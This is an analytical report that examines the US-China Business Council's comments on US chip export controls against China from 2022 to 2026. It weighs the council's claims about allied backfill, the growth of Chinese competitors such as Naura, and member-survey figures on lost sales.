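# The US-China Business Council's response to US chip export controls on China

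## The council, the chip rules and the comment process

The US-China Business Council (USCBC) is a nonprofit trade association of about 270 American companies that do business in China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and of the machines that make them. The council has answered each main round of restrictions with written comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It accepts that some controls are necessary, but argues that these reach too far and that American companies lose sales to Chinese and third-country suppliers because the United States often acts without its allies.

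### Whom the council speaks for

The council dates from 1973. It had nearly 280 member companies from many sectors in January 2023 and around 270 in March 2025. Its comments on the chip rules discuss problems facing freight companies, cloud providers, videogame console makers and suppliers of parts for chipmaking machines. In an October 2024 news release, *USCBC Concerned Proposed US Export Control Rules Are Too Broad*, the council expressed concern about the effect of a separate set of controls on healthcare and consumer products.

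The US-China Business Council represents firms that earn money in China, and export controls cut off some of that income. In its March 2025 filing, the council says that many members depend on their share of the Chinese market. It argues that Chinese revenue pays for research and jobs in the United States, so a loss to its members is also a loss to the country. This financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the council's figures against other sources.

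Craig Allen led the council from July 2018 to the end of 2024, when Sean Stein took over. Allen had been deputy assistant secretary for China at the Commerce Department, which houses BIS. He had also worked at the US embassies in Japan, China and South Africa and served as ambassador to Brunei, according to a biography that SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, published with the abstract of a 2023 speech.

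The council's record on the chip rules consists mainly of formal filings, annual member surveys and remarks by its presidents. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, responded faster, publishing its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) on the day the first rule came out. Allen's remarks could be quite general. After the December 2024 rules, he told a conference that the two countries had entered an era of tighter control over technology and that he still hoped for cooperation on global challenges, according to *Appeal for levelheaded cooperation expressed* (Deng, 2024) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The details of the council's case are in its filings, which readers need to know the rules to understand.

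### What each round restricted

BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022. It required exporters to obtain a licence to send China the most capable computing chips, or computers containing them, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most applications. Exporters also needed a licence for a range of goods bound for supercomputers in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the policy as a landmark in US-China relations and names Nvidia and AMD among the chip designers it excluded from the high-end Chinese market.

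A control on American exports alone would have let foreign factories fill the same orders with American tools. BIS therefore wrote two new foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, tools or components. It also widened an existing rule to cover 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the government's register of buyers that pose a security concern.

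The same rule reached back from the chips to the factories. BIS put certain chipmaking machines on its control list and added a catch-all control: an exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help produce chips at a Chinese plant working beyond set thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the release of that day, gives the thresholds:

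- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned plants above these lines faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge applications for plants owned by multinationals case by case.

The US-person restrictions went further because they applied to people and companies rather than goods. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if US export law did not cover the equipment itself. Earlier limits on Americans generally applied only if they knew their work served a prohibited use, such as a missile programme. In the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry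 and Security (BIS) explained that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made this hard to know. The new restriction therefore applied even when Americans could not determine the end use.

A year later, on October 17, 2023, BIS revised the thresholds after learning that chips just outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the barred ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the changes. BIS dropped a test based on how fast chips exchange data, kept the test of raw performance and added one for performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. For certain chips just below the thresholds, sellers had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to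 decide whether the sale needed a licence.

The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Under a new headquarters test, a controlled chip needed a licence anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the equipment controls to more types of machine and to 21 other embargoed countries. It also required licences for chips going to more than 40 further countries from which, according to *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), buyers might pass them on to China. In April 2024, BIS issued another rule, announced in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), largely to answer industry's questions about these changes.

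BIS issued the third round of controls in two parts, six weeks apart. On December 2, 2024, it placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Two more foreign direct product rules brought certain foreign-made machines under US control if they contained any American chip and the seller knew they were going to China or to certain listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes the package.

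The January 2025 rule dealt with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs and do not always know what they are making. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also cross the performance threshold, and that a customer could order a chip just under the warning level and have another firm package it into something stronger. The rule required foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless one of three conditions was met: BIS had approved or authorised the designer, the foundry packaged the chip itself outside China and other embargoed places and verified the transistor count, or an approved packaging company verified the count. *Commerce Strengthens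 Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) presents these requirements as a way to stop chips being diverted to China.

Throughout, BIS gave much the same purpose for the controls, which was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. It said that advanced chips and supercomputers help China's armed forces design weapons, including nuclear ones, and make decisions faster, and that they help the state monitor its citizens. In December 2024 BIS also listed impairing the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese semiconductor industry as one of two primary objectives. The 2022 rule had already described domestic production of these chips in China as contrary to US interests, but the new objective makes success harder to achieve, because slowing China's whole advanced chip industry is harder than keeping American chips out of Chinese weapons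 programmes.

### Commenting on a rule already in force

According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), a US agency normally publishes a proposed rule and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then responds to the major criticisms and issues a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency can skip the proposal by issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect as soon as it is published. The agency then collects comments and may revise the rule.

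The guide describes this as a procedure for cases where an agency has "good cause" to skip the proposal, as in an emergency. BIS did not have to show good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rulemaking from the ordinary requirements of notice, public participation and delayed effect. In 2022 BIS also invoked a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs. It had no legal duty to ask for comments on the chip rules, but it did so.

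The equipment controls took effect on October 7, 2022, the US-person restrictions on October 12 and the chip controls on October 21. Comments were originally due by December 12, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended the deadline to January 31, 2023. When the council filed its comments on January 13, its members had already been subject to the equipment controls for fourteen weeks. It was too late to ask BIS to delay the rule, but the council could still ask for amendments.

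The council objected to this and asked BIS to disclose future changes before they took effect. BIS had cited an urgent need to counter China's actions. Speed also has a clear practical advantage, since giving American exporters sixty days' warning would also give Chinese buyers that long to stock up. The council's filing does not address that problem.

The council has a stronger case on costs. For a significant rule, agencies ordinarily have to estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives. BIS classed the 2022 rule as a military or foreign affairs matter, which exempted it from that requirement. It also did not have to analyse the effect on small businesses, because it had published no proposal. BIS did estimate the paperwork, at 1,700 extra licence applications a year taking 29.4 minutes each, or about 830 hours in total, but this estimate did not include lost sales. The council's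 first two filings both ask BIS to assess how the controls affect American competitiveness and manufacturing jobs, which is close to what the normal procedure might have required.

Comments still had some effect, though mostly on the next rule. BIS cited public comments among its reasons for dropping the data-exchange test in 2023, and it presented the January 2025 foundry rule as a response to repeated requests for guidance. In practice, the council was advising on the next rule while its members complied with the current one. In October 2024, by contrast, two BIS rules on military and other end users were still proposals, so the council could warn about what would happen if BIS adopted them as written.

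### The three filings

BIS extended the comment period in every round, and the council used the extra time.

| Rules released | In force | Final comment deadline | Council's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | In stages, October 7 to 21, 2022 | January 31, 2023 | January 13, 2023 |
| October 17, 2023 | Mostly mid-November 2023 | January 17, 2024 | January 2024 |
| December 2, 2024 | Same day, with some compliance delayed to December 31 | March 14, 2025 | March 2025 |
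| January 15, 2025 | January 16, 2025, with compliance from January 31 | March 14, 2025 | March 2025 (same document) |

The second filing, the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, is dated January 17, 2023, but the year should be 2024. The filing discusses the rules of October 2023, and the council's website stores it under January 2024. BIS had also set January 17, 2024 as the comment deadline in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

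All three filings endorse the protection of national security and ask for controls that are narrower, clearer and shared with allies. The first, the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), mostly asks for definitions, such as what counts as a "facility" and whether an American who processes a payment but never handles the goods is providing "support" for chip production. The second repeats the endorsement but limits it to technologies with "clearly defined" security applications, and it asks for thresholds that rise as technology advances. In the third, from March 2025, the council reports lost revenue and layoffs among its members before it discusses the value of export controls, and it wants BIS to re-examine the whole system.

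The council's endorsement is also limited in scope. In January 2023 it said it supported licensing rules aimed at "identifiable military end users and uses". BIS had written the October 2022 rule on the premise that exporters often cannot identify those users in China, because military-civil fusion hides them among civilian firms. In the abstract for his 2023 speech, published by SEMI, Allen objected to that premise, calling it a slippery slope to treat all Chinese commercial activity in chips as potentially military. The council therefore supports a smaller programme than the one BIS is running, and a better definition of "facility" would not resolve that disagreement.

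## Why the council says controls by the United States alone fail

The council wants a smaller programme of controls because it thinks foreign competitors will make the sales that American companies lose. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker wants an etching machine and the US government will not let Lam Research, an American toolmaker, sell it one. The chipmaker can turn to Tokyo Electron in Japan or Naura in Beijing. In the council's account, China still gets the machine, Lam loses income that would have paid for research, and a competitor gains it. If the competitor is Chinese, the control has also helped the industry that the US government wanted to hold back.

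The council makes two arguments that it often conflates. The first is that Japanese, Dutch and Korean suppliers fill the orders American companies must refuse, because their governments have looser rules. The second is that Chinese suppliers grow when American ones leave. An agreement among allies would stop their suppliers from filling those orders, but it would not stop Chinese suppliers and could well help them grow. If Japan's Tokyo Electron also had to refuse an order, China's Naura would be the only supplier left.

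### How the claim grew

In January 2023 the US-China Business Council was still predicting that if allies did not adopt similar controls, their companies would earn extra revenue and new supply chains would form with American firms "designed out". A chipmaker that builds its production line around another supplier's machines will also need that supplier's parts and service, so an American supplier can lose far more than the initial sale.

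A year later the US-China Business Council said this was happening. It wrote that US firms had lost market share because of differences between American and allied rules, while China's access to equipment had not been much reduced. It added that some technology members had lost sales because customers expected controls that never came. Narrower rules would not necessarily prevent such losses, since customers would still fear the next round of controls.

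By March 2025 the US-China Business Council was more worried about Chinese competitors than Japanese or Dutch ones. Its *Comment on “Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions”* argued that controls were "empowering" Chinese companies by removing their American rivals, an obstacle they had always faced. The council acknowledged that China had pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since the 1960s, but argued that controls had accelerated the effort. In November 2025 it extended the argument well beyond chips, in response to a rule that applied US restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Its *Comment on Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* argued that the danger of foreign competitors replacing American suppliers was especially acute for ordinary American goods that no other country controls.

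Craig Allen, then the council's president, became blunter over the same period. On October 28, 2023, eleven days after the second round of chip rules, he told a forum in Guangzhou that both countries might be putting too much emphasis on national security. His speech, *USCBC President Craig Allen Gives Remarks at the International Finance Forum* (Allen 2023), did not mention the chip controls. In May 2024, on a panel with US trade officials at a Georgetown University conference, he said that coordination with allies was "not going very well" and that Europeans and Japanese "rejoice at the opportunity to sell their products and to backfill behind us". Brian Janovitz of the Office of the US Trade Representative replied that he was disheartened by the remarks and that the administration was making progress, but slowly because other countries have different legal systems. Export Compliance Daily's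 *Allies Continuing to 'Backfill' Items Under US Trade Controls on China* reported the exchange.

Allen gave the fullest version of this argument in December 2024, in *Keynote Speech at Stanford-CSIS Big Data China Annual Conference*. He described a Chinese effort to "delete A", meaning to design American products out. He said that before the controls, Chinese companies had paid little attention when their government told them to buy local. Afterwards, they had little choice but to find partners in Europe, Japan or Korea, or to work with each other. He also argued that the Chinese government had learned from the controls which technologies to subsidise.

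Allen's main example does not fit the argument very well. He said the worst case of "delete A" was information technology purchasing by the government and state companies, which he attributed largely to a secret directive known as Document 79. Earlier in the speech, he had said this directive seemed to cover all foreign equipment and was not specifically anti-American. Such a policy also hurts Japanese and European suppliers, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a control that only the United States applies.

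Other trade groups shared part of the council's case. On the day the first rule came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for targeted controls coordinated with international partners. SEMI, a worldwide association, published Allen's argument in 2023, but its position is more awkward because some of its Japanese and European members can gain if American companies withdraw.

### Where American rules go further than allied ones

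The US-China Business Council's clearest example of a gap between US and allied controls is the restrictions on US persons servicing Chinese chip plants. The council wrote in March 2025 that no allied country had an equivalent, and that American firms had suffered steep losses while foreign competitors gained. According to Allen, many engineers who had to choose stayed in China with their families and went to work for those competitors.

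CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024, says that servicing includes training customers to get the most out of their machines, as well as repairs. Industry sources told CSIS that before October 2022 this sometimes included contract research on advanced chip processes for Chinese clients. The council is right that the restriction takes away valuable business, but the same work taught Chinese companies how to make advanced chips, which is a good reason for BIS to restrict it.

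American rules also cover components designed for controlled machines, but the US-China Business Council wrote in January 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent control on components that their rules did not specifically list. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, made a similar point in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026). He said that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot get American parts, but that Europe and Japan can supply many of them.

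The council also opposed the December 2024 rule that brought certain foreign-made machines with American chips under US control. It predicted that foreign toolmakers would stop buying American components, and that the component makers would then have to charge their remaining American customers more. This is plausible, although the filing gives no example of a toolmaker that had switched. Opposing this rule is consistent with the council's complaint that controls bind only Americans, because it wants allied governments to adopt controls themselves, and a US rule imposed on their companies does not achieve that.

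The last gap is that two governments can require a licence for the same machine and still decide applications differently. The council saw no guarantee that Japan and the Netherlands would match BIS's presumption of denial, but it gave no figures for Japanese or Dutch approvals to support this suspicion.

### Who sold China its chipmaking equipment

In January 2024 the council cited Chinese customs data to show that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from US allies had not fallen meaningfully. Nikkei Asia counts more than $42 billion of these imports from Japan between 2020 and 2025, and $35 billion from the Netherlands.

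But a Dutch sale is not necessarily a lost American one. The largest Dutch supplier, ASML, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML and the Japanese companies Canon and Nikon make commercially viable ones, so no American company could have filled ASML's orders. Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM do compete with American toolmakers, so backfill is a real possibility for their sales. To support its argument, the council needed figures for each type of machine, but it gave only national totals.

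The council made a more serious mistake in June 2026. In *Member Survey 2026*, Sullivan (2026) argues that controls force Chinese buyers to go elsewhere, and cites a fall of more than 34 percent in China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment in 2025. But many of those buyers were still buying from American companies. The figure comes from the Nikkei analysis, in which an industry analyst attributes the rise in shipments from Southeast Asia mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories there. China's direct imports from the United States fell by about $1 billion, while its imports from Singapore and Malaysia together rose by roughly $2.5 billion. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, each made more than 30 percent of their sales in China in their 2025 fiscal years, for a total of nearly $19 billion.

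CSIS found the same pattern over a longer period. In 2021 the three companies' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of all such exports from the United States, and by 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Their revenue from China also grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines before the next controls arrived. If so, some of these sales replaced later ones.

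This weakens the council's claim that controls drain research budgets, at least for the biggest toolmakers so far. They might have sold even more without the controls, but their income from China did not collapse. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, modelled how lost revenue could reduce research spending, but it assumed a complete break with the Chinese market. The evidence that controls harm American manufacturing is stronger. Industry sources told CSIS that companies originally moved much of this production abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

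The council also has some direct evidence that substitutes exist. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 82 percent of companies said their pending licence applications covered items with comparable non-American alternatives. The companies judged for themselves what was comparable. The survey had 31 respondents, but perhaps only 11 or 22 answered this question, since the percentages in this part are multiples of one eleventh.

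Foreign suppliers have joined the controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is needed for the most advanced chips. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to sell one of these machines to SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) concludes that US and allied controls have kept the technology out of China, although Chinese companies still buy older lithography machines and repurpose them. The council can fairly cite this as support for multilateral controls, but it is also a clear exception to the council's broader claim, in the 2026 survey, that export controls are failing to deny China technology.

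Evidence of backfill does not settle whether to loosen American rules or tighten foreign ones. The council wants American and allied rules aligned, and some American restrictions dropped until that happens. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) instead urged Congress to strengthen the equipment controls. In April 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which calls on allies to align and tighten their restrictions, including those on components.

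### The Naura case

The council's main evidence that controls help Chinese companies is a case study of Naura, which makes cleaning, deposition and etching machines. The council wrote that Naura's quarterly revenue had been "stagnant" before 2022. In its March 2025 filing, it reported that Naura's revenue had risen 46 percent in the first half of 2024 from a year earlier. Naura entered the world's top ten equipment makers in 2023 and was sixth by early 2025.

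Naura was growing quickly before 2022. In *北方华创*, a Chinese broker's report on the company, Deng (2021) calculated that revenue grew by an average of 39 percent a year from 2016 to 2020. Naura (2021) reported revenue of 6.06 billion yuan for 2020. Caixin's *Naura Technology Group Co.,Ltd.’s Net Profit Rose 112.9% in 2022* (2023) gives revenue of 14.7 billion yuan for 2022 and a growth rate that implies about 9.7 billion for 2021. Caixin's *Naura Technology Group Co.,Ltd.’s Net Profit Rose 197.3% in First Quarter* (2022) reports growth of 50 percent in the months just before the first chip rule.

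| Period | Growth in Naura's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | 39 percent a year on average |
| 2021 | About 60 percent |
| First quarter of 2022 | 50 percent |
| 2022 | 52 percent |
| First half of 2024 | 46 percent |

The council may have misread uneven quarterly figures. China Audit Asia Pacific (2021), Naura's auditor, notes that the company records revenue from large machines only when the customer accepts them, so revenue can vary widely from quarter to quarter. But the annual figures do not support "stagnant". Allen's claim in December 2024 that Naura's revenue had quadrupled in two years was also wrong. Four times the 2022 figure would be about 59 billion yuan, and Nikkei Asia reports revenue of 27.1 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025.

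A more careful argument is that controls may have helped Naura keep growing at around 50 percent a year by bringing it customers, since that pace is hard to sustain as a company gets larger. But other causes contributed too. Chinese chipmakers were building many new plants, and Naura also sold equipment for making batteries and solar cells, as well as electronic components, which brought in about a fifth of its revenue in 2020.

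Naura also had money from investors before the October 2022 rule. CSIS says the company received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. That year Naura sold new shares for 8.5 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) and its total assets grew by 77 percent, according to its annual report summary, *2021 年年度报告摘要* (2022). If CSIS was counting the share sale, not all of the money was state support. Naura's filing on the sale, *非公开发行 A 股股票之发行情况报告书暨上市公告书摘要* (2021), lists the Swiss bank UBS and ordinary fund managers among the buyers, along with a Beijing fund for chip equipment.

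Alongside the case study, the council said that the share of chipmaking equipment China supplies for itself had risen from 7.2 percent in 2020 to 13.6 percent. The share probably did rise, but estimates of it depend heavily on the definition. For 2020, the research firm ICwise put it at 7 percent, according to a broker's note on Gelonghui, while China's equipment industry association put it at 17.5 percent, according to Finet. CSIS calculated 9.6 percent for 2023 and cited another estimate of 15 percent. The council's figures also start two years before the October 2022 rule, so that rule cannot explain the whole rise.

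### Whether controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

China had set this goal long before. CSIS cites a 2006 science plan and a September 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 industrial policy. The roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to provide 30 percent of the equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre chips before 2025, and for China to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. In his December 2024 speech, Allen recalled a former Chinese industry minister telling him that US export controls had left China no choice but to adopt Made in China 2025. But the roadmap appeared more than two years before the 2018 restrictions on the telecommunications company ZTE, which CSIS treats as the start of the current era of chip controls.

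CSIS also points to industries without controls. The United States did not restrict exports of equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Research spending at eight listed Chinese chip-equipment companies grew very quickly both before and after the October 2022 controls, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021, so the controls do not appear to have started the boom. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* adds that Chinese policy restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies catch up, so American suppliers could expect to lose some of this business even without controls.

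The council nevertheless has good evidence that controls changed how Chinese companies behave. After the ZTE restrictions, the memory-chip maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its production, which involved more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers. Two other CSIS papers come closer to the council's view. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have clearly accelerated the drive for self-reliance. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* blames broad, unilateral restrictions for the move to design American toolmakers out of chip production.

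The YMTC campaign supports the council's claim that American restrictions push Chinese customers away. But it began in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to YMTC, because the company feared future ones. A Chinese chipmaker that has seen several rounds of controls would have little reason to trust that a relaxation would last. CSIS concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its effort, and that the United States should make that effort as slow and expensive as possible.

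CSIS extends this into an argument against the council's reasoning about research money. If sales to China always strengthened American companies and weakened their Chinese rivals, it says, the United States ought to sell China nuclear submarines. The comparison is a little unfair, because the council's case is strongest where a buyer can get a similar product elsewhere, and nobody else is offering China comparable submarines. But it does show that the revenue argument is not enough unless the council can also establish that a substitute is available.

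### AI chips

The council's argument that controls by the United States alone fail is much harder to support for AI chips. Its filings name no Japanese, Dutch or Korean company ready to replace Nvidia, and its case studies and trade figures are about equipment. In January 2024 it warned that controls on cloud computing could send customers to foreign providers, but this was a forecast about rules BIS was still considering. The main substitute for an Nvidia chip in China is a Huawei chip, so coordinating with allies would not solve the problem the council describes.

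Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips are less energy-efficient. The equipment controls are part of the reason. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that they have significantly set back Chinese production of AI chips. The equipment controls therefore help prevent backfill of chips, a connection the council does not discuss.

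Huawei appears to be catching up in some uses. TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. This shows that a leading Chinese developer can run a model for its users on domestic chips, but not that Huawei can make enough of them. Chinese chipmakers also plan to greatly expand advanced production to supply domestic AI chip designers, according to Nikkei Asia.

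Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argues much as the council does that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, says that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's push for self-reliance, but also that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology does not fit Beijing's plans.

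In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* quantified the choice by estimating how many times more computing power the United States would have installed in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, including on chips they rent abroad.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese companies renting American computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
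| Tighter controls, firmly enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Whether Chinese growth is fast or slow, tighter controls leave the United States with a larger lead. The council's argument would matter if the controls caused the faster growth. The United States would then have a fivefold lead under tight controls, no larger than its lead under loose controls and slow Chinese growth, and its companies would have given up the sales. None of the council's filings estimates how much American controls have increased China's production of AI chips.

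## Lost sales and other costs reported by member companies

The council's evidence of what export controls have cost its members comes mainly from its annual member survey. The council publishes the share of companies that lost sales, but not how much they lost. The survey has one question about sales lost because of US-China tensions in general and another about sales lost because of US export controls, and the results are similar enough to be easily confused.

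### Sales lost to customers' uncertainty

The council asks companies whether US-China tensions have affected their business and gives them a list of possible effects. Until 2025, one option was "lost sales due to customer uncertainty of continued supply". This would cover a Chinese factory that buys from a Japanese supplier because it fears a future American ban, even if current rules allow an American company to sell to it.

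| Survey | Respondents | Share reporting these lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 107 | 48% |
| June 2022 | 117 | 45% |
| June to July 2023 | 117 | 51% |
| June to July 2024 | About 140 | 45% |
| March to May 2025 | 130 | 50% |
| February to March 2026 | 175 | 56% (new wording) |

The share was already high before the chip rules. It was 48 percent in the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey* (2021) and 45 percent in its *Member Survey* (2022), four months before the first rule came out. In August 2021, Craig Allen said that Chinese companies in many industries were buying less from American suppliers because they were afraid of ending up on the Entity List, according to Halpert's *USCBC* (2021), an article for the newsletter Inside Trade. The share rose to 51 percent after the first rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Reducing Investment in China, New Survey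 Finds* (2023), but was back at 45 percent a year later.

The highest figure, 56 percent, is hard to compare with the others. *Member Survey* (Sullivan 2026) reports it as an increase of six points, but the option now read "lost sales due to policy restrictions or uncertainty", which also covers sales that a rule prohibited outright. The broader wording may account for some of the increase.

These percentages also cover only some of those surveyed. Export Compliance Daily's *USCBC Members More Concerned About Chinese Tech Self-Sufficiency Push* (2021) describes the 2021 result as a share of the roughly 80 percent of firms that tensions had affected. In 2026, 123 of the 175 respondents answered the follow-up question, so 56 percent is about 69 people, or 39 percent of all respondents.

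The series therefore shows little sign that the chip rules made more companies lose sales in this way. The losses could have grown without the series showing it, because a company that lost one order in 2021 and a hundred in 2025 would give the same answer both times. The series supports the council's point that fear of controls drives customers away, but that fear was widespread before October 2022.

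### Sales lost to Chinese competitors

The council also asks member companies whether US export controls and sanctions have affected them and, if so, how. The last column below is the share of companies affected multiplied by the share of affected companies that lost sales to Chinese competitors.

| Survey | Affected by US controls or sanctions | Of those affected, lost sales to Chinese competitors | Of those affected, lost sales to other foreign competitors | Lost sales to Chinese competitors, as a share of all who answered |
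|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44% | 48% | 30% | 21% |
| 2025 | 43% | 56% | 49% | 24% |
| 2026 | 46% | 61% | 47% | 28% |

The percentages for all three years appear to cover only companies affected by export controls. The US-China Business Council's *Member Survey* (2024) does not state this for its 48 percent figure, but it must be so, since only 44 percent of respondents said that controls had affected them at all. Sullivan (2025), in *Member Survey*, likewise reports a higher percentage of companies losing sales to Chinese suppliers than being affected by controls.

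In March 2025 the US-China Business Council, citing its 2024 figure, told BIS that "48 percent of respondents" had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls. The 48 percent was a share of affected firms. About a fifth of all the companies surveyed had lost sales, but an official reading the council's wording would assume that nearly half had. The 2026 survey was clearer, and the South China Morning Post correctly reported its 61 percent figure as a share of affected firms.

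In 2026, 72 affected respondents answered the question about effects. Sixty-one percent of them is about 44, or a quarter of all 175 respondents. The table's 28 percent is slightly higher because 16 people did not answer the first question. The increase from 56 to 61 percent amounts to only about four respondents.

Changes in who replied could also have produced part of that increase. Technology companies, which are more exposed to controls than food companies, for example, rose from 13 percent of respondents in 2025 to 17 percent in 2026. The 2025 survey counted 130 member companies, while the 2026 survey counted 175 "respondents" based in both countries, so some companies may have answered more than once.

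Other results from 2026 were less alarming. The percentage of affected respondents that had lost market share in China fell from 59 to 50, and the percentage that had lost sales to other foreign competitors fell by two points. Sullivan writes that a growing share of companies report lost sales, which is true of sales lost to Chinese competitors but not of those lost to Japanese or European ones. The percentage that had lost sales to other foreign competitors had risen by 19 points the year before, which fits the council's argument about backfill much better.

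### How much the chip rules explain

The survey has no separate question about the chip rules, so a company can answer yes because of a sanction on a Chinese customer or a control on an aircraft part. About 73 respondents in 2026 said controls or sanctions had affected them, but only about 30 of the 175 respondents were technology companies. Even if all 30 were affected, more than half of the affected respondents were in other industries.

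The council takes this as a sign that controls affect companies well beyond the semiconductor industry. That may be right, since the chip rules also affect freight companies and parts suppliers, but it makes the 61 percent a weak guide to what the chip rules in particular have cost. Sullivan notes that reported harm rose in 2025 after the new restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment in late 2024, but calls this only a correlation.

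Chinese policy is another likely cause of the same losses. In 2025, 58 percent of companies reporting harm from China's industrial policies said customers were moving to domestic or other non-American suppliers, close to the 56 percent who blamed export controls for sales lost to Chinese suppliers. A company could report the same lost customer under both headings. In the US-China Business Council's 2024 survey, 71 percent said their Chinese competitors had improved through a mix of industrial policy and market forces, so members also found the causes hard to separate.

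In 2026, 39 percent of the companies that answered the question about tensions also reported losing sales because of American tariffs, and 28 percent because of Chinese tariffs. When the council asked what was holding back profits in China, 65 percent chose competition from Chinese companies, 34 percent chose tariffs, and only 19 percent chose US government policy or regulation. Export controls may have caused some of the Chinese competition, but the survey cannot show how much.

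The sample also has problems. Respondents belong to an association that lobbies on these rules, and members with a grievance have more reason to respond. On the other hand, the survey would miss any company that lost its Chinese business and left the council. The results are good evidence that dozens of American companies believe the controls have cost them sales, but much weaker evidence of how common this is among American exporters or of what would have happened without the controls.

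### Losses in dollars and delayed licences

The council's 2024 survey reports that between 2018 and 2023 BIS approved licences for China worth $335 billion and rejected applications worth $545 billion. The $545 billion is not a reliable measure of lost sales, because an application can overstate what a customer would have bought, and several suppliers may apply to fill the same order. The rejected applications come to about $90 billion a year. Lost sales are unlikely to have been that high, because total American goods exports to China were only about $142 billion in 2024, judging by the fall that Sullivan reports for the following year.

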